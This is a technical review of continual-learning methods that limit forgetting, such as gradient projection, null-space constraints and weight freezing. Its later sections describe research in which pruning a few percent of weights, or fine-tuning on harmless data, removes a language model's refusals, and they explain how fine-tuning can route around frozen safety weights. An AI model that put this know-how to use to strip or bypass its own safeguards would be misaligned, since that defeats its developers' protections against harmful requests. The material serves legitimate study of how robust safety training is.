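According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), networks in practice often operate far from the lazy regime because their internal representations adapt to the data. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues measured this in image classifiers of ordinary size in *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020). The kernel changed rapidly during the first two or three passes through the data, then kept changing at a steady rate. Within four passes it performed three times as well as the initial kernel, so the change that violates the theorem's assumption is also a large part of how networks learn.

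*On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) describes the later, more stable phase of training as approximately linear. This is somewhat encouraging for OGD, which records its gradients after training on the old task has finished. But Fort and colleagues trained on the same data throughout, and a new task could cause another period of rapid change.

Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, studied how lazy training affects forgetting in networks that learn one task after another. They varied a setting from 0, fully lazy training, to 1, strong feature learning, which means changing the internal representations. When ResNets (a common type of image classifier) learned CIFAR-10 in stages, forgetting rose sharply above a setting of about 0.1, where final accuracy also peaked. Making the network wider reduced forgetting only if it also made training lazier.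 These runs used ordinary training without projection, so a network forgets less even without OGD under the conditions where OGD's guarantee holds. But when the networks trained on all the data together, stronger feature learning lowered the error.

The theory does not yet cover feature learning. Graldi and colleagues point out that Bennani and colleagues' results don't extend to it, and *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) derives explicit bounds on forgetting for a two-layer network but leaves feature learning as an open problem.

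To estimate how much outdated gradients matter, Bennani and colleagues built OGD+, a variant that keeps some old examples and recomputes their gradients at the end of each task. The table shows the average accuracy loss on earlier tasks, in percentage points, after 15 tasks for the digits, 20 for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 10 for CUB200 (200 classes).

| Dataset | Weights per training example | OGD | OGD+ |
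|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled digits | 2 | 9.71 | 5.98 |
| Rotated digits | 2 | 17.77 | 8.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28 | 20.86 | 21.59 |
| CUB200 | 1,166 | 12.99 | 12.89 |

Recomputation halved forgetting on rotated digits but made no difference on the two photograph datasets. Bennani and colleagues attribute this to the networks used for photographs having many more weights per example, so their gradients change less. In a separate test, widening the networks did reduce forgetting on the stored examples, as the theorem predicts. But OGD still lost 13 and 21 points on the photograph datasets. Either most of that forgetting was on examples outside the memory, or the gradients changed during each task, which OGD+ would not correct for. A-GEM's results give the second explanation some support. It protects fewer directions than OGD but recomputes them at every step, and it did better than both versions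 of OGD on most of the datasets.

OGD doesn't reliably beat carefully tuned training without a constraint. Bennani and colleagues compared it with Stable SGD, which is ordinary training with settings chosen to find flat minima and keep later steps short. Stable SGD had higher average accuracy on rotated digits (88.9 percent against 79.2 for OGD) and CIFAR-100 (72.9 against 61.8). OGD did better on scrambled digits (85.0 against 78.2), and the two were about equal on CUB200.

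### The null-forgetting constraint

Lanzillotta and colleagues derived a guarantee for OGD that doesn't require the gradients to stay fixed during training. It uses their condition from the forgetting expansion, ΔᵀHΔ = 0 with H summed over the old tasks, which they call the null-forgetting constraint. The guarantee again assumes that training on each task ends near a minimum and that the tasks' solutions lie close together.

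If each old task's loss is at a minimum, its Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, so ΔᵀHΔ, which sums over the old tasks, can be zero only if every task's term is zero. Each new task generally adds sharp directions to the sum, leaving fewer directions for the next task's updates.

OGD satisfies the constraint because, near a minimum, the Hessian is approximately an average of terms JBJᵀ, one for each old example. The columns of J are the output gradients that OGD stores, and B contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. If Δ is orthogonal to every column of J, then JᵀΔ = 0 and each term contributes nothing. Lanzillotta and colleagues measured a similarity of about 0.7 between the full Hessian and this approximation, where 1 means identical, so the approximation is fairly rough in practice.

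This argument needs only the first assumption. The second is needed to conclude that the constraint gives zero forgetting, as the a × b network shows. With the loss ½(ab − 1)², the Hessian at (1, 1) is [[1, 1], [1, 1]], so every move (t, −t) satisfies the null-forgetting constraint exactly. But the move with t = 1 raises the loss from 0 to 0.5.

### Rotated digits at two learning rates

Lanzillotta and colleagues tested the second assumption by deliberately violating it, on the same rotated digits they had used to check the expansion. Their network had about 18,000 weights and learned five rotations from −45 to 45 degrees. They trained it at learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.01, with the same number of passes through the data. Plain training moved the weights almost seven times as far at the higher rate.

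They compared plain training with OGD and with a direct version of the null-forgetting constraint, which computes the old Hessians and projects each update away from their sharpest directions. At the low rate, the two projection methods performed equally well. OGD also came close to meeting the constraint, with ΔᵀHΔ averaging 0.0001 over the tasks, compared with 0.27 for plain training. At the high rate, both methods led to about as much forgetting as plain training. Projection away from stored activations, the subject of the next section, kept forgetting low at both rates.

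OGD therefore works only over short distances, and nothing in the algorithm keeps them short. The low learning rate was a thousandth of the high one, with no extra training time, so the network probably also learned less of each new rotation. Farajtabar and colleagues had used a rate between the two, 0.001, partly because larger rates made OGD worse.

### Blocking the sharpest directions in larger networks

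For larger networks, Lanzillotta and colleagues approximated the constraint by projecting out only the 10 or 20 sharpest directions of each old task. They used a ResNet with half a million weights and a vision transformer with 12 million, again at a low learning rate. On CIFAR-10, divided into five tasks, projecting out 20 directions per task cut average forgetting from 2.5 to 1.4 percentage points in the ResNet and from 3.1 to 0.6 in the transformer. The table gives the results for CIFAR-100, divided into 20 tasks of five classes each. New-task accuracy is the percentage accuracy on each task just after the network trained on it.

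| Directions blocked per old task | ResNet: forgetting | ResNet: new-task accuracy | Transformer: forgetting | Transformer: new-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 50.7 | 25 | 47.9 |
| 10 | 22 | 46.6 | 16 | 40.9 |
| 20 | 16 | 41.9 | 11 | 37.3 |

Forgetting fell with each increase in the number of blocked directions, although the results varied widely between runs. New-task accuracy also fell, so there was less accuracy to lose. Subtracting forgetting from new-task accuracy gives the ResNet a final average accuracy of roughly 22 percent without projection and 26 percent with 20 directions blocked. Guessing among five classes would give 20 percent.

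The loss of new-task accuracy weakens the best argument for constraining weights, that blocking the few directions that cause most of the damage should hardly interfere with new learning. By the last task, the ResNet had at most 380 directions blocked out of half a million, yet blocking 20 per task lowered its new-task accuracy by nine points on average. The transformer lost almost 11 points with an even smaller share of its directions blocked. This fits the finding by Peng and colleagues that new-task updates concentrate in the old task's sharpest directions, since blocking those directions would remove much of the new task's updates. Longer training might recover some of the accuracy, since the networks made only ten passes through each new task's data at a low learning rate.

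## Projecting updates away from stored activations

*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) introduced Gradient Projection Memory (GPM), which kept forgetting low in the rotated-digits test even at the high learning rate, where OGD failed. GPM records the inputs that each layer receives on old data, then allows only weight changes that leave the layer's outputs for those inputs unchanged. In its ideal form, it preserves the network's outputs on the stored examples exactly, however far the weights move, but practical versions fall short of this.

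### From old inputs to forbidden directions

A typical network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W and applies a fixed function such as ReLU to the product. The resulting vectors, called activations, are the inputs to the next layer.

If training changes W by ΔW, the layer's product Wx becomes Wx + ΔWx, so it stays the same whenever ΔWx = 0. This holds however large ΔW is, because the product is linear in W even though the whole network is not.

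Ordinary training violates this condition whenever new activations overlap with old ones. The gradient for a new example is δx′ᵀ, where x′ is the layer's input on that example and δ is the error vector passed back from the later layers. With learning rate η, one step changes the weight matrix's product with an old input x by −ηδ(x′·x). This change is zero if x′ and x are at right angles. When they aren't, GPM removes the part of x′ that lies along the old activations.

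When training on a task ends, Saha and colleagues run a random sample of its examples through the network and collect each layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix. They then apply singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the inputs' total squared length, or energy, lies along each. GPM keeps the top directions until they account for a chosen share of the energy, usually 95 to 99 percent. If the columns of M are the directions kept, training on the next task replaces each gradient G with

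G − GMMᵀ

After each further task, GPM adds whatever new directions that task's activations need.

A stored direction has one number per layer input, so it is much shorter than an OGD gradient. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, GPM stores at most 4,096 directions of 4,096 numbers each. On scrambled digits, GPM used about 400 times less memory than OGD.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) arrived at the same constraint independently in *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning*. For each layer, their method keeps the average of xxᵀ over all old inputs x to that layer, a matrix whose size doesn't grow with the number of examples or tasks. If this matrix maps a direction v to zero, then the average of (x·v)² is also zero, so v is at right angles to every old input. The method confines weight changes to these directions, which form the matrix's null space.

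Wang and colleagues project the step that Adam proposes rather than the gradient, so Adam's rescaling can't move the update back into forbidden directions. But the projected step may raise the new task's loss. Suppose the old input is (1, 1), so the allowed direction is (1, −1), and the new loss's gradient is (1, 3). If Adam rescales the gradient to (1, 0.3), its projection onto the allowed direction is (0.35, −0.35). The weights then move by (−0.35, 0.35) times the learning rate, which raises the new loss by about 0.7 times the learning rate.

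### Why outputs on stored inputs stay identical

Let x₁, x₂, …, x_L be one old example's inputs to layers 1 to L when the old training ended. Suppose that each layer's weight change satisfies ΔW_l x_l = 0 and that nothing else in the network changes. The proof goes through the layers in order.

Layer 1 receives the data itself, which training can't alter. If layer l still receives x_l, its product is (W_l + ΔW_l)x_l = W_l x_l, and the fixed function turns this into the same x_{l+1} as before. By induction, every layer receives its old input, and the network's final output is unchanged.

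The supplement to *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning* (2021) extends the argument from one training step to many. An allowed step leaves the old activations exactly unchanged, whatever the learning rate, so the stored copies are still correct for the next step. OGD lacks this property because its stored gradients become outdated as the weights change.

The proof requires everything else that shapes the activations to stay fixed. Many layers add a bias, a trainable constant, to the product of their weights and input, and changing it would shift the output for every input. Normalization layers, which rescale activations, have trainable values with the same effect. Saha and colleagues used networks without biases and fixed the normalization parameters after the first task. A trainer who wants biases could treat each one as a weight on a constant input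 of 1 and append that 1 to every stored activation vector. In most of the GPM experiments, each task also had its own final layer, so the network needed a label identifying which task each image came from.

The constraint is stricter than preserving the outputs requires. In the network with output a × b, each layer has one weight and one input. When a = b = 1, protecting the old input 1 forbids any change to either weight, because the first layer's input is 1 and the second layer's input is a, which is also 1. GPM therefore rules out doubling a and halving b, even though that would leave every output the same.

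### The theorem with a block-diagonal Hessian

Lanzillotta and colleagues also prove, with more assumptions, that GPM satisfies their null-forgetting constraint. The proof assumes that old training ended near a minimum and that the Hessian is block-diagonal, meaning that every second derivative involving weights from two different layers is zero. For ReLU networks whose Hessian is block-diagonal at every weight setting, they conclude that GPM causes no forgetting anywhere in weight space.

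Real networks generally don't have such a Hessian. In the a × b network, for example, the two weights belong to different layers, and the old loss ½(ab − 1)² has a cross-derivative of 1 at a = b = 1.

The layer-by-layer proof shows that the assumption is unnecessary when the constraint holds exactly. If a change Δ satisfies the constraint at every layer, so does any fraction of Δ. The old outputs are therefore constant along the straight line from θ₀ to θ₀ + Δ. The old loss has no curvature along that line, so ΔᵀHΔ = 0 for the full Hessian H, including the entries that link different layers. The result doesn't depend on ReLU or on the old training having reached a minimum.

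### Inputs outside the stored span

The guarantee covers only activations in the span of the stored ones, that is, those that are weighted sums of them. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and the only stored input is (1, 0). An allowed update can add anything to the second column of the weight matrix, because that column multiplies the second input, which is 0. If training adds (10, 0), then

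ΔW = [[0, 10], [0, 0]]

The output at (1, 0) doesn't change, but the output at the nearby input (1, 0.1) shifts by (1, 0). If training had added (1000, 0) instead, the output at (1, 0.1) would have shifted by (100, 0), and the output at (1, 0) would still be the same.

If r is the part of an input that lies outside the stored span, the layer's product changes by ΔWr. GPM's guarantee for stored inputs holds for updates of any size, but GPM puts no limit on the size of ΔW, so even a very small r can produce a large change. After an update, a language model could give exactly the same answer as before to a stored request but a very different answer to a rewording of it.

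Some inputs outside the stored sample are also fully protected, but only if their activations lie in the stored span at every layer. An input that is a weighted sum of stored examples at the first layer may have activations outside the span at the second, because the functions between layers are nonlinear.

### Leakage from the energy threshold

The guarantee is no longer exact, even for the stored examples, when GPM keeps only 99 percent of the energy. Suppose the old inputs to the layer above are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). The direction (1, 0) carries 99.01 percent of their energy, so GPM stores only that direction. An input with 1 percent of its energy outside the stored span still has a tenth of its length there, and the same update shifts the outputs on the two old examples by 1 and −1.

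Wang and colleagues accept this kind of approximation because the average of xxᵀ seldom has a true null space in practice. They treat directions as free if their singular values are at most a chosen multiple of the smallest one. In an image classifier trained on ImageNet, with a multiple of 50, the free directions held less than 5 percent of the energy at every layer. *LibContinual* (2025), a software library for comparing methods, describes the null-space constraint as strictly avoiding interference with old features, which is true only of an exact null space, not the approximate one the method uses.

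*Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (2026) applies the projection, with a threshold of 0.99, to part of a model that handles both images and text. It is more careful in its claims, arguing only that the update has a limited first-order effect on old features.

Leakage at one layer also affects later layers. Once the first layer's output shifts, the second layer's input differs from the stored one, and the induction fails from there on. Peng and colleagues propose an additional projection that could limit the damage. Their method removes the part of an update that reads from old activations and also the part that writes to output directions to which the old loss is sensitive. Whatever leaks through the first projection should then have little effect on the old loss, at least for small updates. The second projection also restricts learning further.

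The table shows the average final accuracy, in percent, that Saha and colleagues report for GPM, with the average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks in brackets.

| Method | Scrambled digits, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | miniImageNet, 20 tasks | Five different datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGD | 82.6 (14) | – | – | – |
| EWC | 90.0 (4) | 68.8 (2) | 52.0 (12) | 88.6 (4) |
| GPM | 93.9 (3) | 72.5 (0) | 60.4 (0) | 91.2 (1) |
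| Joint training | 96.7 | 79.6 | 69.5 | 91.5 |

GPM's forgetting on CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet rounds to zero despite the leakage. A classifier's answer changes only when another class overtakes the top one, so scores can shift slightly without affecting accuracy. Saha and colleagues measured the shifts, ΔWx, directly and found that they were centered on zero and spread more widely at lower thresholds, where forgetting was also higher.

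Leakage caused more forgetting in the null-space method. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) lists the method's average accuracy loss on earlier tasks as 3.0 points on CIFAR-100 in 10 tasks, 3.7 points in 20 tasks, and 7.2 points on TinyImageNet in 25 tasks. EWC lost about as much (2.8, 3.7 and 6.7 points), but its final accuracy was 4 to 7 points lower. In these tests, the constraint outperformed EWC's penalty because it allowed better learning, not because it reduced forgetting.

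### Running out of room

A higher threshold reduces leakage but leaves fewer directions for new learning. A layer with n inputs has only n independent directions, so when the stored span includes all of them, the only allowed update is zero.

Saha and colleagues found that five dissimilar image datasets used up 78 percent of the available directions. They expect the memory to fill up faster when tasks have little in common, and once it is full, the network can learn nothing more. On scrambled digits, they lowered the first layer's threshold to 0.95 so that their small network could still learn. The constraint may also have limited learning on CIFAR-100, where GPM forgot almost nothing but finished 7 points below joint training. GPM must have learned those tasks less well to begin with, though another possible reason is that joint training can use every task's data to build shared features.

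The conflict is more severe for language models. If a layer has 4,096 inputs, activations from 4,096 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) could span every direction. That is only several pages of text, and the behavior worth preserving covers far more. Guaranteeing all of it would probably rule out any update, so any useful guarantee has to leave out some directions that old inputs use.

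### Key drift

The induction works only if every earlier layer also obeys the constraint. In *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, Wu (2026) calls a layer's inputs its keys, and separates two causes of change in the layer's product. If K contains the old keys as rows and K′ the keys that the same examples produce now, then

K′W′ − KW = K(W′ − W) + (K′ − K)W′

In this formula, the weights multiply the inputs on the right. Projection sets the first term to zero. The second term, key drift, arises when earlier parts of the network change the layer's inputs.

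Suppose the two-input layer from the earlier example must keep its output on (1, 0) unchanged, and its second weight has received the update of 10. If an unconstrained layer before it then changes so that the old example arrives as (1, 0.1), the update shifts the output by 1, even though it satisfies the constraint. The original second weight also multiplies the extra 0.1, so the output would usually have changed even without the update.

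Wu measured how large the second term can be in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 48-layer language model with a built-in lookup table. The model looks up table entries by short sequences of tokens and adds those entries to its activations at the second layer. Wu taught the model to inflect words in seven languages, one after another, by training only the table and freezing every other weight. A frozen layer satisfies any projection constraint because its weights don't change, so all change beyond the table's own contribution came from key drift.

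After the seven tasks, the activations entering the final output layer had moved by 26 percent of their original size on mathematics problems and by 15 percent on code. Frozen layers sometimes amplified the drift. In the last layer's feed-forward block, the input for mathematics problems had moved by 22.2 percent and the output by 74.5 percent.

Large drift didn't always mean forgetting. The loss on the mathematics answers hardly changed, and it fell for a LoRA version whose activations had moved by 97 percent. Wu explains that drift matters only when it is in a direction to which the output layer is sensitive. Drift was more harmful on the languages the model had already learned. Their activations moved by 26 to 62 percent between the end of training on each language and the end of the sequence, and the average loss on the correct answers rose by 0.31, about as much as when Wu trained a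 single LoRA addition on all seven languages (0.30). Across tasks and methods, forgetting correlated strongly with this drift (a rank correlation of 0.85).

These results come from a single training run and don't test a projection method. But they show that protecting most of a model's layers is not enough if something before them can change. The exception in Wu's analysis follows the same induction as the proof for GPM. If an old input uses no table entry that later training rewrote, its activations stay identical at every layer.

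### Protecting the weights' own directions in language models

GPM needs activations from old data, which people fine-tuning a language model rarely have. Two recent methods instead choose the protected directions from the weights. SVD writes a weight matrix as a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. Each term takes the input's component along vᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value σᵢ, and outputs the result along uᵢ. Both methods assume that the terms with the largest singular values contain most of what the model has learned.

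Xiong and Xie (2026), in *OPLoRA*, apply this idea to LoRA. They project LoRA's update on both sides, so that it has no component in the weight matrix's top k input or output directions. They prove that this leaves the top k terms of the matrix exactly unchanged. Their software finds these terms approximately, so the protection is inexact in practice, but with k = 128, only 0.3 percent of the update's energy remained in the protected output directions of the matrix they examined.

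This theorem preserves part of the weight matrix but doesn't guarantee that the network's behavior stays the same. For a layer with the weight matrix [[10, 0], [0, 1]], protecting the top singular term fixes the output for the input (1, 0). If the old data consist only of the input (0, 1), the constraint doesn't restrict the output on that data at all. Real activations have some component in every direction, so part of each one lies outside the protected set. The condition ΔWx = 0 therefore generally fails at the first layer, and the layer-by-layer proof can't begin.

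The measured benefit of OPLoRA was small. Xiong and Xie fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on commonsense questions and tested it on three other skills.

| Method | Mathematics | Programming | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 29.08 | 20.2 | 43.06 |
| OPLoRA, 16 directions | 29.08 | 20.2 | 43.06 |
| OPLoRA, 128 directions | 29.88 | 20.4 | 43.63 |

The largest gain on this model came after fine-tuning on mathematics, when accuracy on a set of easy science questions was 67.3 percent with 128 protected directions and 62.2 percent with LoRA. Xiong and Xie don't list the original model's scores, so it isn't clear how much forgetting there was to prevent.

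*Towards Continual Learning* (Chavan, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same two-sided projection to ordinary fine-tuning. Its method, Subspace Tuning, protects far more, covering the top 99 percent of each matrix's singular directions. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this leaves 41 free directions on each side, so training can adjust 41 × 41 = 1,681 independent quantities out of nearly 17 million.

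Like Wang and colleagues, they project the step that the optimizer proposes. They tested the effect of this choice by training a small Qwen model on eight short sentences with Adam. When they projected only the gradient, Adam's rescaling put 69 percent of the final weight change back into protected directions, and the loss on unrelated sentences rose by 0.72. When they projected the step itself, none of the change entered protected directions, and the loss on unrelated sentences rose by 0.13. Without any projection, it rose by 13.0.

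The main experiments fine-tuned Qwen3-8B separately on science, finance, pathology and medicine. The table gives averages over the four fields, in percent. Earlier abilities are measured by the mean score on five tests of science, general knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions.

| Method | New task | Earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 71.0 | 81.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.8 | 37.6 |
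| OPLoRA, original settings | 74.7 | 63.1 |
| OPLoRA, 99 percent protected | 74.8 | 73.1 |
| Subspace Tuning | 75.7 | 79.6 |
| Subspace Tuning, directions recomputed every 10 steps | 79.5 | 74.9 |

Subspace Tuning kept nearly all of the earlier abilities and learned the new tasks about as well as ordinary fine-tuning. Recomputing the directions from the current weights improved learning but weakened retention, because the method then protects the current model rather than the original. Larger models forgot less. After longer training on science, a model with 1.7 billion weights lost 8.0 points on earlier abilities, while one with 14 billion lost 0.9 points.

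But the method did much less well on another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Subspace Tuning lost 5.6 points of earlier ability after training on tool use and 4.7 after medical questions, compared with 11.3 and 7.1 for ordinary fine-tuning. After training on science, it lost 5.7 points and ordinary fine-tuning lost 5.5. Chavan and colleagues had lowered the protected share to 90 percent for this model because 99 percent left too little room to learn the task. Subspace Tuning also leaves the normalization parameters and the embeddings that turn tokens into the first layer's inputs free to change, so key drift could begin before the first protected matrix.

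It isn't yet clear why protecting these directions works as well as it does. The top singular directions may carry the model's general abilities, as Chavan and colleagues suggest, or such a tight restriction may preserve behavior mainly by keeping the model from changing much. Protecting the same number of random directions would help separate the two explanations. The baseline may also exaggerate the benefit, since the main experiments used the same learning rate for ordinary fine-tuning and Subspace Tuning instead of choosing one for each. Judging by the unconstrained runs of Joshi and colleagues, a gentler run of ordinary fine-tuning might have scored well above 37.6. None of the five tests measures refusals, which other projection methods are designed to protect directly.

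## Freezing the weights that carry refusals

Freezing weights requires no approximation of curvature or activations, but the free weights can still change the network's outputs. Two methods from 2016 and 2017 guarantee that outputs on the old task stay exactly the same by preventing new weights from affecting anything that task uses. People who freeze the weights behind a language model's refusals usually can't isolate the remaining weights this way.

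### Freezing everything the old task uses

*Progressive Neural Networks* (Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that adds a new network, or column, for each new task and freezes the earlier ones. The new column receives the old columns' activations through extra connections, but no connection runs from new to old. Later training therefore can't change anything the old columns compute. The drawback is that the whole network grows with every task.

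*PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) fits several tasks into one network of nearly constant size. After training on the first task, it prunes each layer by setting the smallest weights, usually 50 or 75 percent of them, to zero. It retrains the remaining weights to recover accuracy and then freezes them. It then trains the pruned weights on the next task and repeats the procedure. Biases and normalization parameters stay fixed after the first round. For each task, the network stores a mask that records which weights belong to that task or an earlier one. When the network runs an old task, it uses that task's mask to set the weights assigned to later tasks to zero.

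With PackNet's mask for the old task applied, the network is the same one that finished training on that task, so its outputs are identical for every input, however much the other weights have changed. Gradient Projection Memory preserves outputs only for inputs whose activations lie in the stored span. PackNet's guarantee also doesn't depend on a low learning rate or on the tasks having nearby solutions.

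Pruning before the freeze slightly reduces accuracy on the old task, but the loss happens only once. Pruning half the weights of an image classifier raised its ImageNet error from 28.4 to 29.3 percent. The error stayed at 29.3 percent while the network learned to recognize bird species, car models and types of flowers. With a form of distillation instead of freezing, the ImageNet error rose to 39.2 percent. Later tasks have fewer free weights. The error on cars was 16.0 percent when the network learned them first and 19.9 percent when it learned them third.

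The guarantee depends on a task label, which selects the mask or column the network uses. Suppose a unit has a frozen weight of 2 on its first input, and pruning has set the weight on its second input to 0. For the input (1, 1), it outputs max(0, 2 + 0) = 2. Training on a new task may then change the second weight to −3. Unless the mask removes that weight, the unit now outputs max(0, 2 − 3) = 0 for the same input, even though the frozen weight is still 2.

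Mallya and Lazebnik also tried a version that needs no mask. It frees whole units and cuts every connection from the freed units to the old ones, so information flows only from old to new, as in a progressive network. The old outputs then stay exactly the same with all the weights active. But they could free only about 30 percent of the units, nearly all in the last layers, and the error on cars was 34.8 percent, versus 14.0 percent with the mask. Each task also has its own output layer, so someone still has to choose which task's answer to use.

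A chatbot receives harmful and harmless requests through the same interface, with no label to tell them apart. A developer could keep the original model and send it every harmful request, but a classifier would first have to recognize those requests, and the refusals would be only as reliable as the classifier.

### Finding the weights specific to refusals

Without a label, a developer might try to freeze only the weights that matter most for refusing. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for those weights in Llama-2-chat, a family of language models that Meta trained extensively to refuse harmful requests.

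They used two sets of examples, one of harmful requests with the model's own refusals and one of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. For each weight w, they computed the score

|w · ∂L/∂w|

where L is the negative log-probability of the response, and averaged it over the examples in each set. The score estimates, to first order, how much the loss would change if w were zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1, for example.

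Many weights score high on both sets, because a model has to understand a request before it can refuse it. Wei and colleagues therefore took the weights with the highest safety scores and left out those that also ranked high for general ability. They call the remaining weights "safety-critical neurons", although each is a single entry in a weight matrix.

These made up less than 3 percent of the weights. Setting 2.4 percent of the weights to zero in the 7-billion-weight model raised its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model doesn't refuse, from 0 to 0.92. Average accuracy on six tests of general ability fell from 0.58 to 0.51. Guessing would score about 0.38, because most of the tests offer only two or four answers. The model therefore lost about a third of its lead over guessing, though Wei and colleagues regard the drop in accuracy as mild.

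Researchers have also done the opposite, copying weights from safety-trained models into counterparts without safety training. According to *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), copying the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, transferred at least 2.7 times as much refusal as copying the attention layers, which combine information across tokens. But copying additional safety-trained blocks sometimes made the model refuse less. A weight's effect on refusals therefore depends on the other weights, so a score computed on the original model may become inaccurate once fine-tuning changes them.

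### The freezing experiment

Wei and colleagues then froze the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuned the others on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. The table shows the attack success rate after this fine-tuning.

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
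| 29% | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 48% | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 67% | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The frozen weights were those with the highest safety scores, including some that also matter for general ability, so they were a different set from the 3 percent. But the 3 percent had also come from the top few percent of safety scores. If the same scores determined both sets, even the smallest freeze should have included nearly all of the 3 percent.

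After 10 examples, freezing two-thirds of the weights more than halved the attack success rate. After 100 examples, it made a difference of only 5 requests in 100, which could be chance. Freezing therefore delayed the loss of refusals without preventing it. The delay may have had little to do with which weights were frozen, since a network with fewer free weights may change more slowly. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen weights would test this.

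The largest freeze left more than two billion weights free to change. Wei and colleagues counted any response without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack, so some of these responses may have contained nothing harmful. But that affects every row of the table and doesn't explain why freezing helped so little.

### Two ways around a frozen unit

The pruning experiment shows that these weights are necessary for refusal. Freezing them would work only if they were also sufficient to produce a refusal, however the rest of the network changed. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may create new pathways that bypass the frozen weights. This is rerouting, a change in behavior caused by changes to the free weights alone.

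A small example shows two ways this can happen. Suppose a model refuses a request when its refusal score is higher than its compliance score, and a harmful request is encoded as the input x = 1. An upstream weight u = 2 turns this input into a harm signal h = u·x = 2. A frozen unit then computes the refusal score, max(0, 3h − 2) = 4. A separate weight v = 1 gives a compliance score of v·x = 1, so the model refuses.

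In the first kind of rerouting, the upstream weights change so that the harm signal reaching the frozen unit is too weak to trigger a refusal. If training lowers u to 0.5, the harm signal falls to 0.5 and the refusal score falls to max(0, 1.5 − 2) = 0. The compliance score is still 1, so the model complies. This is the same key drift that can defeat projection methods.

In the second kind, a parallel path outweighs the frozen unit. Suppose training raises v to 6 but leaves u at 2, so the refusal score is still 4. The model now complies, even though the refusal unit's input and output haven't changed. Freezing u as well wouldn't have prevented this, because u stayed the same anyway.

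Freezing only the highest-scoring weights rules out neither kind, while PackNet rules out both because it freezes the upstream weights and its mask removes the new path.

LoRA freezes every original weight matrix, but fine-tuning with it can still weaken refusals. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, the standard Llama-3.1-8B chat model complied with 6.2 percent of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 2.4 percent after LoRA training on 100 harmless examples, and 44.8 percent after training on 5,000. Switching off LoRA's trained addition would restore the original model exactly, much as PackNet's mask does, but users normally run the model with the addition on.

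Wei and colleagues' result is consistent with rerouting, but they didn't trace how the fine-tuned model came to comply. One could do this by restoring the frozen weights' original inputs. If the refusals returned, changes in the upstream weights would be responsible for the compliance. If the frozen weights were already receiving nearly the same inputs as before and the model complied anyway, a parallel path would be the more likely cause.

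The scores may also have missed some weights that refusals depended on. Each score is based on removing one weight at a time. If either of two weights is enough to produce a refusal, removing just one changes little, so both can score low. Like the empirical Fisher matrix, the scores also mostly reflect the refusals the model is less certain about.

### Do networks have spare routes?

Rerouting would be easier if networks already contained several routes to the same output, since training could strengthen one of them. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from ablation, in which researchers remove or replace one component's output while the network runs and observe how the rest responds.

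In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ablated the layers of a 7-billion-weight language model one at a time as it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport a named athlete played. When they replaced an attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt, a later attention layer often contributed more to the original answer. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. For ablated layers in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that earlier researchers had suspected of causing such backups.

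The effect is less consistent on ordinary text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, in models from several families. Later components compensated only partly, by an amount that varied widely from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30 percent of the repair came from the normalization step before the output. Removing a head's contribution usually shrinks the vector that reaches this step, which then scales up whatever remains, even if no other component takes over the head's function.

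*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a way to find backup heads by removing the main ones and then measuring how much each remaining head's importance grows. In 11 of 12 held-out tests, this growth correlated positively with the repair each head provided.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of what looks like repair after an ablation comes from interactions already present before it. Suppose one component adds 4 to the score of the right answer, and a second always subtracts half of what the first adds, for a net contribution of 2. Removing the first leaves the second with nothing to subtract, so the net contribution falls to 0. The score drops by 2 instead of 4, as if the network had repaired half the damage, even though no backup component has become active.

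To test this, Ahmad and colleagues gradually weakened the main signal that four language models use to classify statements as true or false. Of the 81 components they examined, 68 responded in proportion to the change, whereas a backup that switched on only when the signal failed would do nothing at first and then respond suddenly. Of those 68, 52 opposed the main signal and 16 reinforced it. Standard ablations replace a component's output with zero, an average or a value from another prompt, so they remove different, uncontrolled amounts of the signal. This could explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda found. However, Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights were visibly linked to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may differ elsewhere in the network.

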